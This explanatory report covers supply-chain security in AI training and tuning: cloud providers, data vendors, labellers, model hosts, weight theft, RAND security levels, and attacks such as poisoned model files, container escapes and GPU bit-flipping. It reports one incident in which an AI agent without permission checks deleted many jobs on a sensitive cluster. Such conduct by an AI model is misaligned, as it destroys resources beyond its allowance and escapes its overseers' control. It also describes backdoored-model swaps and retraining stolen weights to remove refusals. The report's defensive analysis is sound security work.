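# Cloud Providers, Data Owners and Data Providers in the Security of AI Training and Tuning

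## Who takes part in training and tuning a model, and what does each hold?

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. Making one takes data, people to prepare and label it, a lot of computing power and, very often, an existing model to start from. Few organisations own all of these, so most buy, rent or download what they lack. As a result, each party holds something the others depend on, such as confidential records, labels, access keys or the model itself. The security of training and tuning concerns how these parties can harm one another, on purpose or by accident, and what an intruder can do after breaking into any of their systems.

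A data owner is the organisation that owns a dataset used to train the model and decides how that data is used. A data provider is a third party that supplies, sells, collects or labels data for someone else's model. The model developer designs and directs the training. A model provider supplies a trained model as the starting point for further training, and a cloud provider rents out computing, storage or ready-made training services.

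Suppose a hospital group wants a model to sort radiology reports by urgency. The group is the data owner because it has several years of reports, and it is also the model developer because its own technical team directs the work. Its radiologists have no time to label thousands of old reports as urgent or routine, so it pays an outside vendor, a data provider, to do it. The team starts from an open-weight language model, which anyone may download and run, and the company that published it is the model provider. The group has no suitable machines, so it rents them from a cloud provider.

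### How a model is made

Most current models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strengths of those connections are the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. In the hospital group's case a training example is one report together with its correct label. The model guesses a label, the training program measures the error, and the program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a batch of examples B, one such step is

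w′ = w − η · ∇L(w, B)

Here w stands for all the weights and L for the error. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the program moves the weights the opposite way, and the learning rate η sets how far. The program repeats this step for each batch and occasionally saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume after a crash.

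Most of the parties are responsible for some part of that line. The hospital group and its labelling vendor supply B, and the model provider supplies the starting value of w. The developer chooses η and L, and the cloud provider's machines do the arithmetic. Anyone who can change any of these inputs or the arithmetic can change the finished model.

Before any of this, the group collects and prepares the data. It first pulls reports from several hospital systems into one store. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), the first survey of threats to AI by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes a built-in conflict at this stage, because owners keep data in separate compartments to control access and protect privacy but must bring it together for analysis. Staff then prepare the reports by correcting inconsistencies, removing or replacing patients' names, turning text into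 numbers and attaching the labels.

Training and tuning then run side by side. Tuning, in its older sense, means choosing settings that the model cannot learn from the data, such as the learning rate or the batch size. Developers run the training several times with different settings and compare the results on a separate validation set. Fine-tuning is a different activity, in which the developer takes an already trained model and continues the weight updates on a smaller dataset. The hospital group has a strong reason to fine-tune. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

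Deployment puts the finished model to use, here in the hospitals' reporting software. The group keeps monitoring the model and repeats the whole chain to retrain it when new scanners or reporting habits make the old examples unrepresentative.

### What there is to protect

An asset is anything in this chain worth protecting. ENISA sorts assets into six groups: data; models; actors; processes; tools and computing environment; and "artefacts" such as access lists and data policies. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) instead uses five technical layers: data, software, storage, system and network. It puts passwords, tokens and cryptographic keys in the data layer, with datasets and model parameters. This makes sense for a project on rented machines, because a stolen key to the hospital group's cloud account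 gives access to the records, the code and the weights together.

Some of these assets need no new kind of protection. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) recommends ordinary measures where they suffice, such as encrypting stored training data, and new ones for risks largely specific to AI, such as backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger.

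Security specialists judge harm to an asset against three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see private information, and the hospital group loses it if a stranger reads the reports or copies the weights. Integrity means that nobody alters things without permission. Someone who switched a handful of labels from "urgent" to "routine" would breach it, even if no data leaked. Availability means that the service stays usable, which fails if the cloud goes down during a training run or the only checkpoint disappears. ENISA derives a longer list of properties from these three. Accountability, for example, suffers when integrity fails, because nobody can then reliably link an action to the person who took it.

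*Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published with partners from 18 other countries, connects the aims to attacks specific to AI. Poisoning threatens integrity or availability by altering training data or model parameters to change what the model does. Extraction threatens confidentiality by recovering confidential data or parameters from a trained model. Evasion feeds a finished model inputs altered to mislead it. It needs no access to the training, so it matters less for the relations between these parties.

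### The 2020 map

ENISA divides the life of an AI system into twelve stages and lists the actors and assets that belong to each. Data scientists appear in every stage but the last, and data engineers appear in most. The other four parties appear much less often.

| Stage | Main assets at this stage | Data owner, data provider, model provider or cloud provider present |
|---|---|---|
| Business goal definition | Requirements, test cases | Data owner |
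| Data ingestion | Raw data, storage, access lists, cloud | Cloud provider, data owner, data provider |
| Data exploration | Public datasets, statistics, plots | Data owner |
| Data pre-processing | Cleaned, labelled and augmented data | None |
| Feature selection | Reduced dataset, selection algorithm | None |
| Model selection or building | Training data, training algorithm, architecture | None |
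| Model training | Training and test data, weights, cloud | Cloud provider |
| Model tuning | Validation data, training settings, cloud | Cloud provider |
| Transfer learning | Training data, pre-trained model, computing platform | Model provider |
| Deployment | Running model, hardware and software | None |
| Maintenance | Running model, monitoring tools | None |
| Business understanding | Use case, business model | None |

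A separate ENISA catalogue of 74 threats describes what can go wrong with each party. For cloud providers, the most serious threat is the replacement of a model with a backdoored version. ENISA lists this threat twice, once as deliberate abuse and once as a mistake, and both times names cloud providers and the stages of "model training or transfer". In another entry, an outsider exploits a weakness at the cloud provider to replace the real model file with a poisoned one.

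ENISA covers data providers under the heading of compromised data brokers. A broker can insert malicious records or delete existing ones to remove a feature from the data, and either can also happen by accident. ENISA includes a commercial variant, in which data is used because it is available, without regard to its quality, and the model learns from records that do not reflect the phenomenon being modelled. It classes all of these as threats to integrity and availability. A separate entry covers the possibility that data providers or model providers infer confidential data. How much a supplier's altered records can change a model is a separate question for experiments.

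Data owners can cause problems as well as suffer from them. They may withhold data because it contains business secrets or because they do not see its value, and they may deliberately publish a skewed selection. ENISA also notes that owners tend to be far removed from the raw data and can fail to supply good data for that reason. If the hospital group's management leaves out one clinic because its records are embarrassing or difficult to export, the model will probably do worse on that clinic's patients, even without an attacker.

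The remaining entries concern dependence on suppliers. A cloud or storage provider can fail, which ENISA counts as a threat to confidentiality as well as availability. A supplier can break its service agreement. A customer can also be locked in to one provider with no realistic alternative. ENISA says lock-in may not be a cybersecurity threat, though the lack of a backup can hamper operations.

### Where the map falls short

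The most serious weakness in ENISA's survey is its assumption, stated in a footnote, that the data sources for AI are protected and secure. This is a defensible way to keep a first survey manageable, but it is hard to reconcile with the agency's own entry on compromised brokers, and it leaves out the stage where a data provider has the most influence.

Later work does not accept this assumption. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labelling enough data is too difficult and expensive. They see this reliance as an opportunity for supply-chain attacks and insiders. The FBI's joint guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), lists two risks at the collection stage, the data supply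 chain and maliciously modified data. The guidance's other issuers include the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied foreign agencies, according to a client summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). In the 93 threats that Foundjem and colleagues gathered, data collection is among the phases that attackers target most, alongside testing, training and everyday use of the model. This ranking partly reflects what researchers like to study, because 55 of the threats come from academic papers and only 38 from databases of attacks and incidents.

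ENISA also says it has only "briefly highlighted" cloud threats, although it believes that most AI systems run on cloud infrastructure, and it refers the reader to its separate publications on cloud risk. ANSSI gives the subject far more weight. It describes three pillars of the AI supply chain: computing capacity, models with their software libraries, and data. It notes that the companies behind each pillar may differ widely in how well they handle security. It calls the compromise of hosting infrastructure "a plausible and critical attack vector" that defenders must consider throughout the life of a system. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, also counts infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as separate components of the chain.

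ENISA uses "model tuning" to mean choosing the training settings. Most people now use the term for what the hospital group does, which ENISA calls "transfer learning": the user organisation takes a pre-trained model and trains it further. For that stage, ENISA lists the model provider and the data scientists but no cloud provider or data owner, so its list leaves out the company that rents machines to the hospital group and whoever owns the patient records.

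ENISA says that transfer learning can count as part of model training and that the earlier steps also apply to it, so the cloud provider in the training row could be read as taking part in transfer learning too. The threat catalogue supports this reading, since it describes cloud providers replacing models during "transfer". But this reading does not account for the data owner, which is missing from both rows. The asset lists suggest an oversight, because they place training data and computing platforms at the transfer-learning stage, and somebody must own the data and run the platforms.

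Two smaller gaps matter for the hospital group. The 2020 map lists labelling as a process within data preparation, done by "human experts" or other AI applications, and does not assign it to an outside company. The agency's list of likely attackers includes criminals, states, hacktivists and business competitors, but it includes suppliers only as contractors with access to an organisation's own networks, whereas the hospital group's data sits on the supplier's network.

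### A corrected map

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language model into 32 stages in four layers: data, model, distribution and application. It separates two activities when there is a material change in who has access, what they can access, or how they reach it.

Their worked example is a language model fine-tuned twice, as is common. The developer first trains it on pairs of instructions and good responses. In the second stage, alignment, people rank alternative answers and the developer trains another model, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. Most earlier schemes treat the two as one stage, although different people could corrupt each. Whoever assembles the instruction pairs could corrupt the first, while a ranker or someone who trains the reward model could corrupt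 the second. A developer who checks only the instruction pairs would therefore miss tampering with the rankings.

Batzolis and colleagues built their scheme by reasoning from earlier frameworks and published attacks, and they describe their rule for separating stages as a heuristic. The scheme also barely covers rented machines. It lists "infrastructure operators" among possible threats, but its example is a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models, rather than a company that rents out processors. The table below therefore takes its stages from Batzolis and colleagues, with some merged and goal-setting restored from the 2020 map, and its parties from ENISA's threat catalogue, ANSSI's three pillars and the way such projects usually run. "Cloud provider" includes specialised AI clouds, which are firms that mainly rent out processors for AI work.

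| Stage | Parties besides the developer | What they hold or can alter | Difference from the 2020 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Data owner | Purpose of the model, limits on the data's use | None |
| Data sourcing | Data owner, data provider, cloud provider | Raw records, storage, access keys | Sources may be unsafe |
| Preparation and versioning | Data owner, cloud provider | Cleaned copies, old versions, records of origin | Adds both parties |
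| Labelling | Labelling vendor and its staff, data owner | Samples that go out, labels that come back | Adds the vendor |
| Synthetic data | Model provider | Examples that a model has generated | New stage |
| Acquiring a model | Model provider, model host | Starting weights and the files that load them | Adds the host |
| Pre-training | Cloud provider, data provider | Text collection, code, checkpoints, weights, computing time | Adds specialised AI clouds and the data provider |
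| Fine-tuning | Cloud provider, data owner, labelling vendor, model provider | Private examples, labels, checkpoints, new weights | Adds all but the model provider |
| Alignment | Labelling vendor, cloud provider | Rankings of answers, reward model | New stage |
| Compression and testing | Cloud provider, data owner | Smaller copies of the weights, test data, results | Adds the data owner |
| Packaging, signing and storing | Model host, cloud provider | Final weights, signing keys | New stage |
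| Deployment and feedback | Cloud provider, data owner | Running model, queries, logs | Adds both parties |

The cloud provider now appears in eight of the twelve rows, compared with three in the 2020 map. Part of the rise comes from the finer division into stages, but part reflects people's use of automated services. ENISA noted in a footnote that such services, available from several vendors, already covered the vast majority of the life cycle. A customer who uploads a dataset to one of these services and gets back a fine-tuned model has handed nearly every stage to one company.

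The other new participant is the model host, of which Hugging Face is the best-known example. The host controls the file between publication and download, so the hospital group has to trust both the company that trained the weights and the site that delivers them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns generally that pre-trained models and third-party datasets can carry an existing compromise into the project that adopts them. Open weights do reduce one kind of dependence, because nobody can recall them after release (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), and the model provider therefore cannot withdraw a copy that the hospital group has already saved.

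The labelling vendor sees patients' reports, perhaps with the names removed, and decides what the model will count as a correct answer. The hospital group may underrate it as a clerical service, since it never touches the training machines. Batzolis and colleagues classify annotators as insiders, whoever employs them, because of what they see and decide. They also find that no outside body checks whether the records of the data's origin are complete before the model's trainers rely on them. In a project like this one, any checking is left to the hospital group.

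One company may fill several rows of the table. The firm that rents out the machines may also have trained the starting model and may run the site that hosts it. The hospital group then needs fewer contracts, but a single break-in or dispute can affect the data, the starting model and the machines together.

### Four ways a party becomes a risk

Whatever a party holds, harm can come about in four ways: malice, error, compromise by an outsider, and legal compulsion. In the case of malice, the party or someone on its payroll means to do damage, as when a labelling worker takes a bribe to mark certain reports as routine. A worker who is tired or has misread the instructions can apply the same wrong label by mistake. An outsider can compromise the party, for instance by stealing the worker's password and editing the labels overnight. Under legal compulsion, a court or government orders the vendor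 to hand over the reports, or orders a cloud provider to stop serving a customer, and the company complies even if it doesn't want to.

ENISA covers the first three for cloud providers. Its examples are a deliberate model swap, an accidental one, and an outsider exploiting a weak provider. It does not cover the fourth. The nine entries in the "legal" category of its threat catalogue deal with issues such as privacy compliance, broken service agreements and lock-in, and none describes an order that forces a provider to disclose a customer's data.

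The four risks need to be considered separately because what makes one unlikely does little to prevent the others. A large cloud provider would risk its whole business by reading hospital records for gain, so it is reasonable to think that malice by the company itself is unlikely. The same commercial incentive encourages careful engineering, but it cannot rule out a misconfigured storage system or a stolen administrator's password, and it offers hardly any protection against a valid court order. Contracts can punish malice and carelessness after the fact, but a clause between two companies does not normally override the law that binds one of them.

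If technical protection let the provider's machines process the reports without the provider being able to read them, the reports would stay confidential whether the threat was a corrupt or careless employee, a burglar or a court order. It is hard to say whether any cloud can offer this for training. Even a perfect version would not protect availability, because the provider could still switch off the machines.

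The four often look alike to the hospital group because a wrong label doesn't show what caused it. ENISA lists several threats under more than one heading because the same event can be an attack or an accident. A check that catches wrong labels is therefore useful before anyone knows who is to blame, but the right response (retraining the staff, changing the passwords or ending the contract) depends on finding out.

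The hospital group can also put itself and the others at risk, because it holds the access keys to its cloud account. If a team member leaves a key in a shared file, an outsider who finds it can reach the records, the vendor's labels and the rented machines, however well the provider guards its buildings.

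## What can a cloud provider or its other customers see and change?

When the hospital group rents a machine, its training program depends on several layers below it: the scheduler that started the job, the identity system that checked its permissions, the storage, the virtual machine, the physical server and the building. The provider runs most of these. Whoever controls a lower layer can usually see or change what happens above it, because the upper layers get their memory, files and permissions from below. Few people at the provider control every layer, though. A technician who replaces disks and an engineer who maintains the identity system have very different powers over the same patient records.

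### From the building to the tuning service

Anyone allowed onto the floor of a data centre can unplug a server, pull out a disk or attach a device to a cable. If someone unplugs a server, the hospital group loses any work done since its last checkpoint. A stolen disk is of little use to the thief if the provider encrypts its disks. Cables are harder to protect because large training jobs run on many processors that constantly exchange weights and gradients. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI from the most capable states, calls for encryption on these links and tamper protection around any memory that holds unencrypted data. It also notes that chip vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

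Each server normally contains a small separate computer, the management controller, which lets the provider remotely restart the machine, reinstall its operating system and update its firmware. Firmware is the built-in software that runs before anything else, so someone who controls it can load an altered system before the customer's software starts, and then read or change everything the customer does. A customer with full control of a physical server might also leave altered firmware behind for the next customer, so a careful provider checks or rewrites the firmware between rentals.

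Many customers rent virtual machines rather than whole servers, and a program called the hypervisor divides each server among them. The hypervisor allocates memory to each virtual machine, so it can normally read or change that memory, or pause the machine and save a complete copy. A copy of the hospital group's machine taken during training would contain the current batch of radiology reports in readable form, along with any passwords the training program had loaded. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips with their own memory. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can block the host machine from accessing that memory, whatever software the host is running. They say that commercial chips still fall short, and that even Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies on protection in the server's main processor.

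The storage system keeps the long-lived copies of the reports, labels, checkpoints and finished weights. Its operators can delete a file or restore an older version even if they can't read it. Replacing the latest checkpoint with an old one would undo days of training. The hospital group can detect this if it keeps a list of file hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever a file does) somewhere the provider doesn't control.

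The identity system decides what each person and program may open. Its administrators can read encrypted files without breaking the encryption, because they can give themselves permission and the storage system will then decrypt the files for them as it would for the hospital group's own staff. Programs also have accounts. A training job uses one while it runs, and if that account can read every folder in the project, so can any code that gets into the job.

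The scheduler assigns jobs to machines. It holds the training script, the settings and the location of the data, and often passes on the passwords that a job needs. Whoever controls it can stop a job or start one with a changed script. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's own report, describes how an AI agent at Anthropic, running without permission checks, deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this, and it learned of the agent only because the jobs had disappeared.

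A managed tuning service puts nearly all of these layers behind a single web form. Amazon Bedrock, for example, lets customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use and tune models, including those of other companies. An architecture overview on AWS Community describes how the data moves through Bedrock. The training examples stay in the customer's storage. A training job in a separate account reads them over a dedicated network connection, with read-only permission, and the tuned model then goes into that account's storage.

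On a rented machine, the hospital group runs its own training code. The provider can still interfere, but its staff would have to do something unusual, such as copying a running machine's memory. In a managed service, the provider's software reads every example and writes every weight as part of its normal operation. The hospital group does not see the training code, so deliberate tampering would be much harder for it to notice.

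The managed service isn't necessarily the worse choice, because a hospital group that runs its own machines must also patch them, configure their storage and manage their passwords, and a small technical team may do this badly. According to AWS's *Data protection* page for Bedrock, AWS protects the infrastructure, while customers control their content and configure the services they use. On the same page, AWS warns customers never to put confidential information into tags or name fields, because it may use what they type there in billing or diagnostic logs. A tuning job named after a patient could therefore expose that name, however well AWS protected the report itself.

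### Encryption and data in use

Encryption works well for data that nobody is using. For data at rest, the storage system scrambles each file with a key, so a thief who takes the disk but not the key can't read the files. For data in transit, the two ends of a connection agree on a key, so anyone tapping the cable between them sees only scrambled traffic. Large cloud providers routinely offer both kinds of encryption.

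Training requires a third state, data in use. To compute the gradient for a batch of reports, an ordinary processor must multiply numbers derived from their text by the current weights, and it needs both unencrypted. The training program therefore fetches the encrypted file, obtains the key and decrypts the contents into memory. From then on, anyone who can read that memory can read the reports.

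Many providers let customers manage their own encryption keys, which protects stored data better than data in use. The hospital group can refuse to release the key to other programs, and it can make the stored copies useless by withdrawing the key when the project ends. But the training job needs access to the decrypted data and runs on the provider's machine. Trusted execution environments are meant to protect data during the run by sealing off part of the processor, even from the machine's operator.

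### What the files are worth to a thief

How much a thief has to copy depends on what they want. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, a plausible size for the hospital group's project. Developers commonly store each weight as a 2-byte number, so the weights take up

8,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 16 GB

Training takes much more memory, because the program keeps several numbers for every weight. In a common set-up with Adam, a widely used method for updating weights, these are the 2-byte weight, its 2-byte gradient, a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight, and two 4-byte running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. That makes 16 bytes per weight:

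8,000,000,000 × (2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 128 GB

Temporary results take up additional memory. A checkpoint can be somewhat smaller because it can leave out the gradients, which the program recomputes at every step. The full state does not fit on a single accelerator with 80 GB of memory, so such a job normally runs on several, and private information travels over the links between them.

Many projects avoid most of this cost by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a fixed starting model behaves. In the most popular method, low-rank adaptation, the developer leaves a large matrix of weights W untouched and trains two thin matrices, B and A. Apart from a scaling factor, the tuned model uses

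W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, adapters of this width on all the large matrices contain about 42 million numbers, which take up 84 MB at 2 bytes each.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time under a cap of 1 GB a day | What it gives them |
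|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 84 MB | Under 1 second | 2 hours | The tuned behaviour, if they also have the starting model |
| Weights | 16 GB | About 2 minutes | 16 days | A complete model to run or retrain |
| Full training state | 128 GB | About 17 minutes | 128 days | The same model, with the means to resume training exactly |

The weights are usually enough for a thief. They can run the model on their own machine, where nobody monitors what they ask it, and they can train it further, for instance to stop it refusing requests. Having the rest of the training state mainly saves them from rebuilding the running averages, which a new training run would do after a while.

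The 84 MB adapter may be the most valuable thing to steal, although it looks the least valuable. The hospital group's starting model is open-weight, so the thief can download it. The adapter contains everything the group paid for, including its radiologists' judgement as recorded in the labels.

Size also determines which defences work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to spot or prevent. Under the cap in the table, a thief would need more than five years to copy out a 2-terabyte model, but only an afternoon to copy out the hospital group's adapter. A small project therefore has to rely on controlling who can open the file.

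### Who holds a model provider's weights?

The companies with the most capable models usually keep the weights private and sell access to the models, often through other companies' clouds. The cloud provider's machines then have to hold the weights.

Bedrock deploys model providers' software in what AWS calls Model Deployment Accounts, with one account per provider in each region where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts and copies each provider's inference and training software into them. Model providers have no access to the accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

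This arrangement protects a customer from the model provider, but it also means that the model provider cannot inspect the place where a copy of its product runs. It does not protect either of them from AWS, whose staff run the accounts.

AWS addresses that with a design it calls "zero operator access". In a post about Mantle, the engine that runs models for Bedrock, AWS says the design removes any technical means for its operators to reach customer data. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all Bedrock models benefit from it. This is a much stronger commitment than a rule forbidding staff to look at the data. However, Mantle is an inference engine, so the claim most clearly covers prompts and answers. The hospital group should ask separately about its training examples. AWS also writes and updates the software that enforces the design.

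A cloud provider can also make exceptions to its limits on staff access, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page lists several. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and its staff may read whatever an automated filter flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. Some business customers are exempt from the Claude rule until the end of 2026. AWS does not share the retained material with the model providers. These are reasonable precautions against misuse, but a customer who has read only "zero operator access" would not expect AWS staff to read a prompt.

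### RAND's five levels

RAND, a US research organisation, gave the field its standard terms for judging such arrangements. Its 2024 report defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should usually withstand, and suggests minimum measures for each. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies.

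| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures that affect hosting |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud data centre, access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, managed keys, encrypted transfer |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
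| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

The cloud provider's role changes as the security levels in this table rise. At SL1, RAND counts the provider as a benefit because a company gets many protections simply by using a modern cloud. By SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and it warns that data centres may need a different layout. Confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments, appears only at SL4. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

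The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the upper levels, which are best read as informed proposals. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about caps on outgoing data, which some considered incredibly useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

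RAND also considered only the theft of weights, so a provider could meet a high level and still alter a customer's model or switch it off. Most of the analysis assumes a foreign state is stealing in secret, and RAND says a company will have a much harder time if its own government uses state power against it. A later RAND report extends the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

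### What laboratories say about partners

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops. The speaker expected this to become rarer. A laboratory that does this does not meet one of RAND's SL2 measures.

Anthropic has published unusually specific statements about its protections. In May 2025 it reported that it had introduced its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include protecting weights against non-state attackers. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a thief with a stolen login cannot perform them from their own machines. It does not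 claim protection against states that target the company specifically or against "sophisticated insiders".

According to the same report, Anthropic served its main commercial models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. These partners matter because each has staff who maintain the machines and an AI business of its own.

Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a discussion site where AI safety researchers often write, had already raised this problem in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that such a team at Google or Amazon, backed by a senior executive, could extract Claude's weights without too much difficulty, though at great risk to the business.

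Two Anthropic staff members replied in Habryka's comment thread. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment it deploys in, including clouds. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He counted people with authorised access at partner companies as insiders, and he doubted that executives would approve such a theft.

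Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about what counts as access. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who can get access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka reasoned that data-centre executives and many technicians fit this description, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky had in mind only people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He thought the others would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, and admitted he was not sure why the policy was worded that way.

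Habryka has the better case on the technical point. Whoever controls a host machine usually controls its memory too, so a definition based on access to systems includes a good part of a cloud provider's operations staff, unless the provider has added barriers that outsiders can't see. Karnofsky is more persuasive on likelihood, since even Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk over the following year. The February 2026 report kept the disputed wording and did not mention partners' staff.

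By August Anthropic was more open about the weakness. According to ai.rud.is, the company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods. It expected this to get harder, partly because new computing capacity was coming online at providers whose security varied in maturity. It also reasoned that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as companies close the legitimate routes to a model's abilities. The public version withholds caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell how well the controls work in practice.

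Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it has achieved itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that the company's 2026 policy recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4.

Thiergart and colleagues describe in a draft what the top level would require of a provider. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend. They propose a network with no outside connection, containing "weight enclaves" that each occupy a single building. Anything too large for an enclave's outgoing data limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible. A public cloud that rents machines to anyone could not meet these requirements without building separate infrastructure.

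### Customers as attackers

Customers can also threaten cloud providers. A provider lets strangers run their own code on its machines, so its security depends on confining each customer's code to the resources that customer rented.

An attacker can use a model file to get out of that space. Pickle, a long-standing format for saving models in Python, stores the model's numbers along with instructions for rebuilding the model, and a program that loads the file carries out those instructions. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others using the same weakness were still turning up a year later. Keras, a popular software library, added a safe mode for a similar problem, but an attacker could get around it by making the file look as if an older version of Keras had saved it. Formats that hold only numbers, such as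 safetensors, remove this particular risk.

Unsafe file loading was among the most frequent issues in 753 developer posts about security that Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) read closely for *Securing the AI Supply Chain*. They had gathered more than two million posts from Hugging Face and GitHub and used a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 about security, including the 753 they read. The 312,868 figure is a rough estimate because they tested the classifier on only 100 posts, but the finding about file loading is based on their own reading.

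If a managed service loads a customer's model carelessly, any code the customer put in it runs on the provider's machine with the loading program's permissions. In November 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported two flaws in Google's Vertex AI. The first let a customised training job use its service account's excessive permissions to reach data across the customer's project. The second let a poisoned model, once someone deployed it, copy the other tuned models in the same project, including their adapters.

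Google fixed both flaws, and Unit 42 did not report any attacks on real customers. Unit 42 demonstrated movement within one customer's project, not one company reading another's models. The finding still matters to the hospital group, because a team member who tried out a model from a public site could have exposed every model the group had tuned, without anyone breaking into Google.

A program that escapes its container threatens other customers on the same machine. A container packages a program with the software it needs and separates it from other programs on the machine. This isolation is weaker than a virtual machine's because all the containers share one operating system. Containers that use Nvidia GPUs commonly rely on the company's Container Toolkit to connect to the hardware, and part of that toolkit runs with full control of the host machine.

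In July 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz published a critical flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit. A malicious container could make the privileged part of the toolkit run the attacker's code, which then controlled the whole machine. On a server shared by several customers, the attacker could have read, altered or stolen all of their data and models. Nvidia released a fix, and Wiz did not report any abuse. Wiz had found another serious escape in the same toolkit in 2024, so a provider would be unwise to rely on containers alone to separate customers. Running each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine would have confined the damage to one customer.

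GPUHammer, an attack that researchers at the University of Toronto published in 2025, needs no software flaw of this kind. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, and accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. Researchers had known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for about a decade. The Toronto team produced it on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU, and changed bits in another user's model on the same card.

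Flipping one bit in a model's weights can be enough to ruin its accuracy. FP16, a common 2-byte number format, uses five bits for the exponent, which sets a number's scale. If the highest of these flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times larger. A single weight of that size can dominate everything the model computes afterwards. In the team's worst case, one flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

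The attacker and the victim had to be using the same GPU, and the attack damaged the model but did not let the attacker read it. Error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs single flipped bits, stops the attack but somewhat reduces speed and memory capacity. Nvidia advised customers to switch it on. The team found no flipped bits on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory.

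In 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge went further by flipping bits in a GPU's page tables, the records of which memory belongs to which program. An attacker who corrupts these tables can read other users' data as well as change it. GPUBreach then takes control of the host machine. All three are laboratory demonstrations on cards with the same family of memory as the A6000.

The hospital group can avoid most of the danger from other customers by renting whole servers for its training runs, as large developers generally do. Its smaller jobs are more exposed, such as a quick test on a cheap shared GPU or work sent to a managed service that puts many customers on one machine. Even on its own server, the group shares the provider's storage, identity system and scheduler with every other customer.

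## Could whoever runs the training tamper with it unnoticed?

A customer of a managed tuning service can't inspect the training code, but it can hold back some examples and test the finished model on them. If the hospital group keeps 1,000 labelled reports to itself and the tuned model sorts nearly all of them correctly, the service seems to have done its job.

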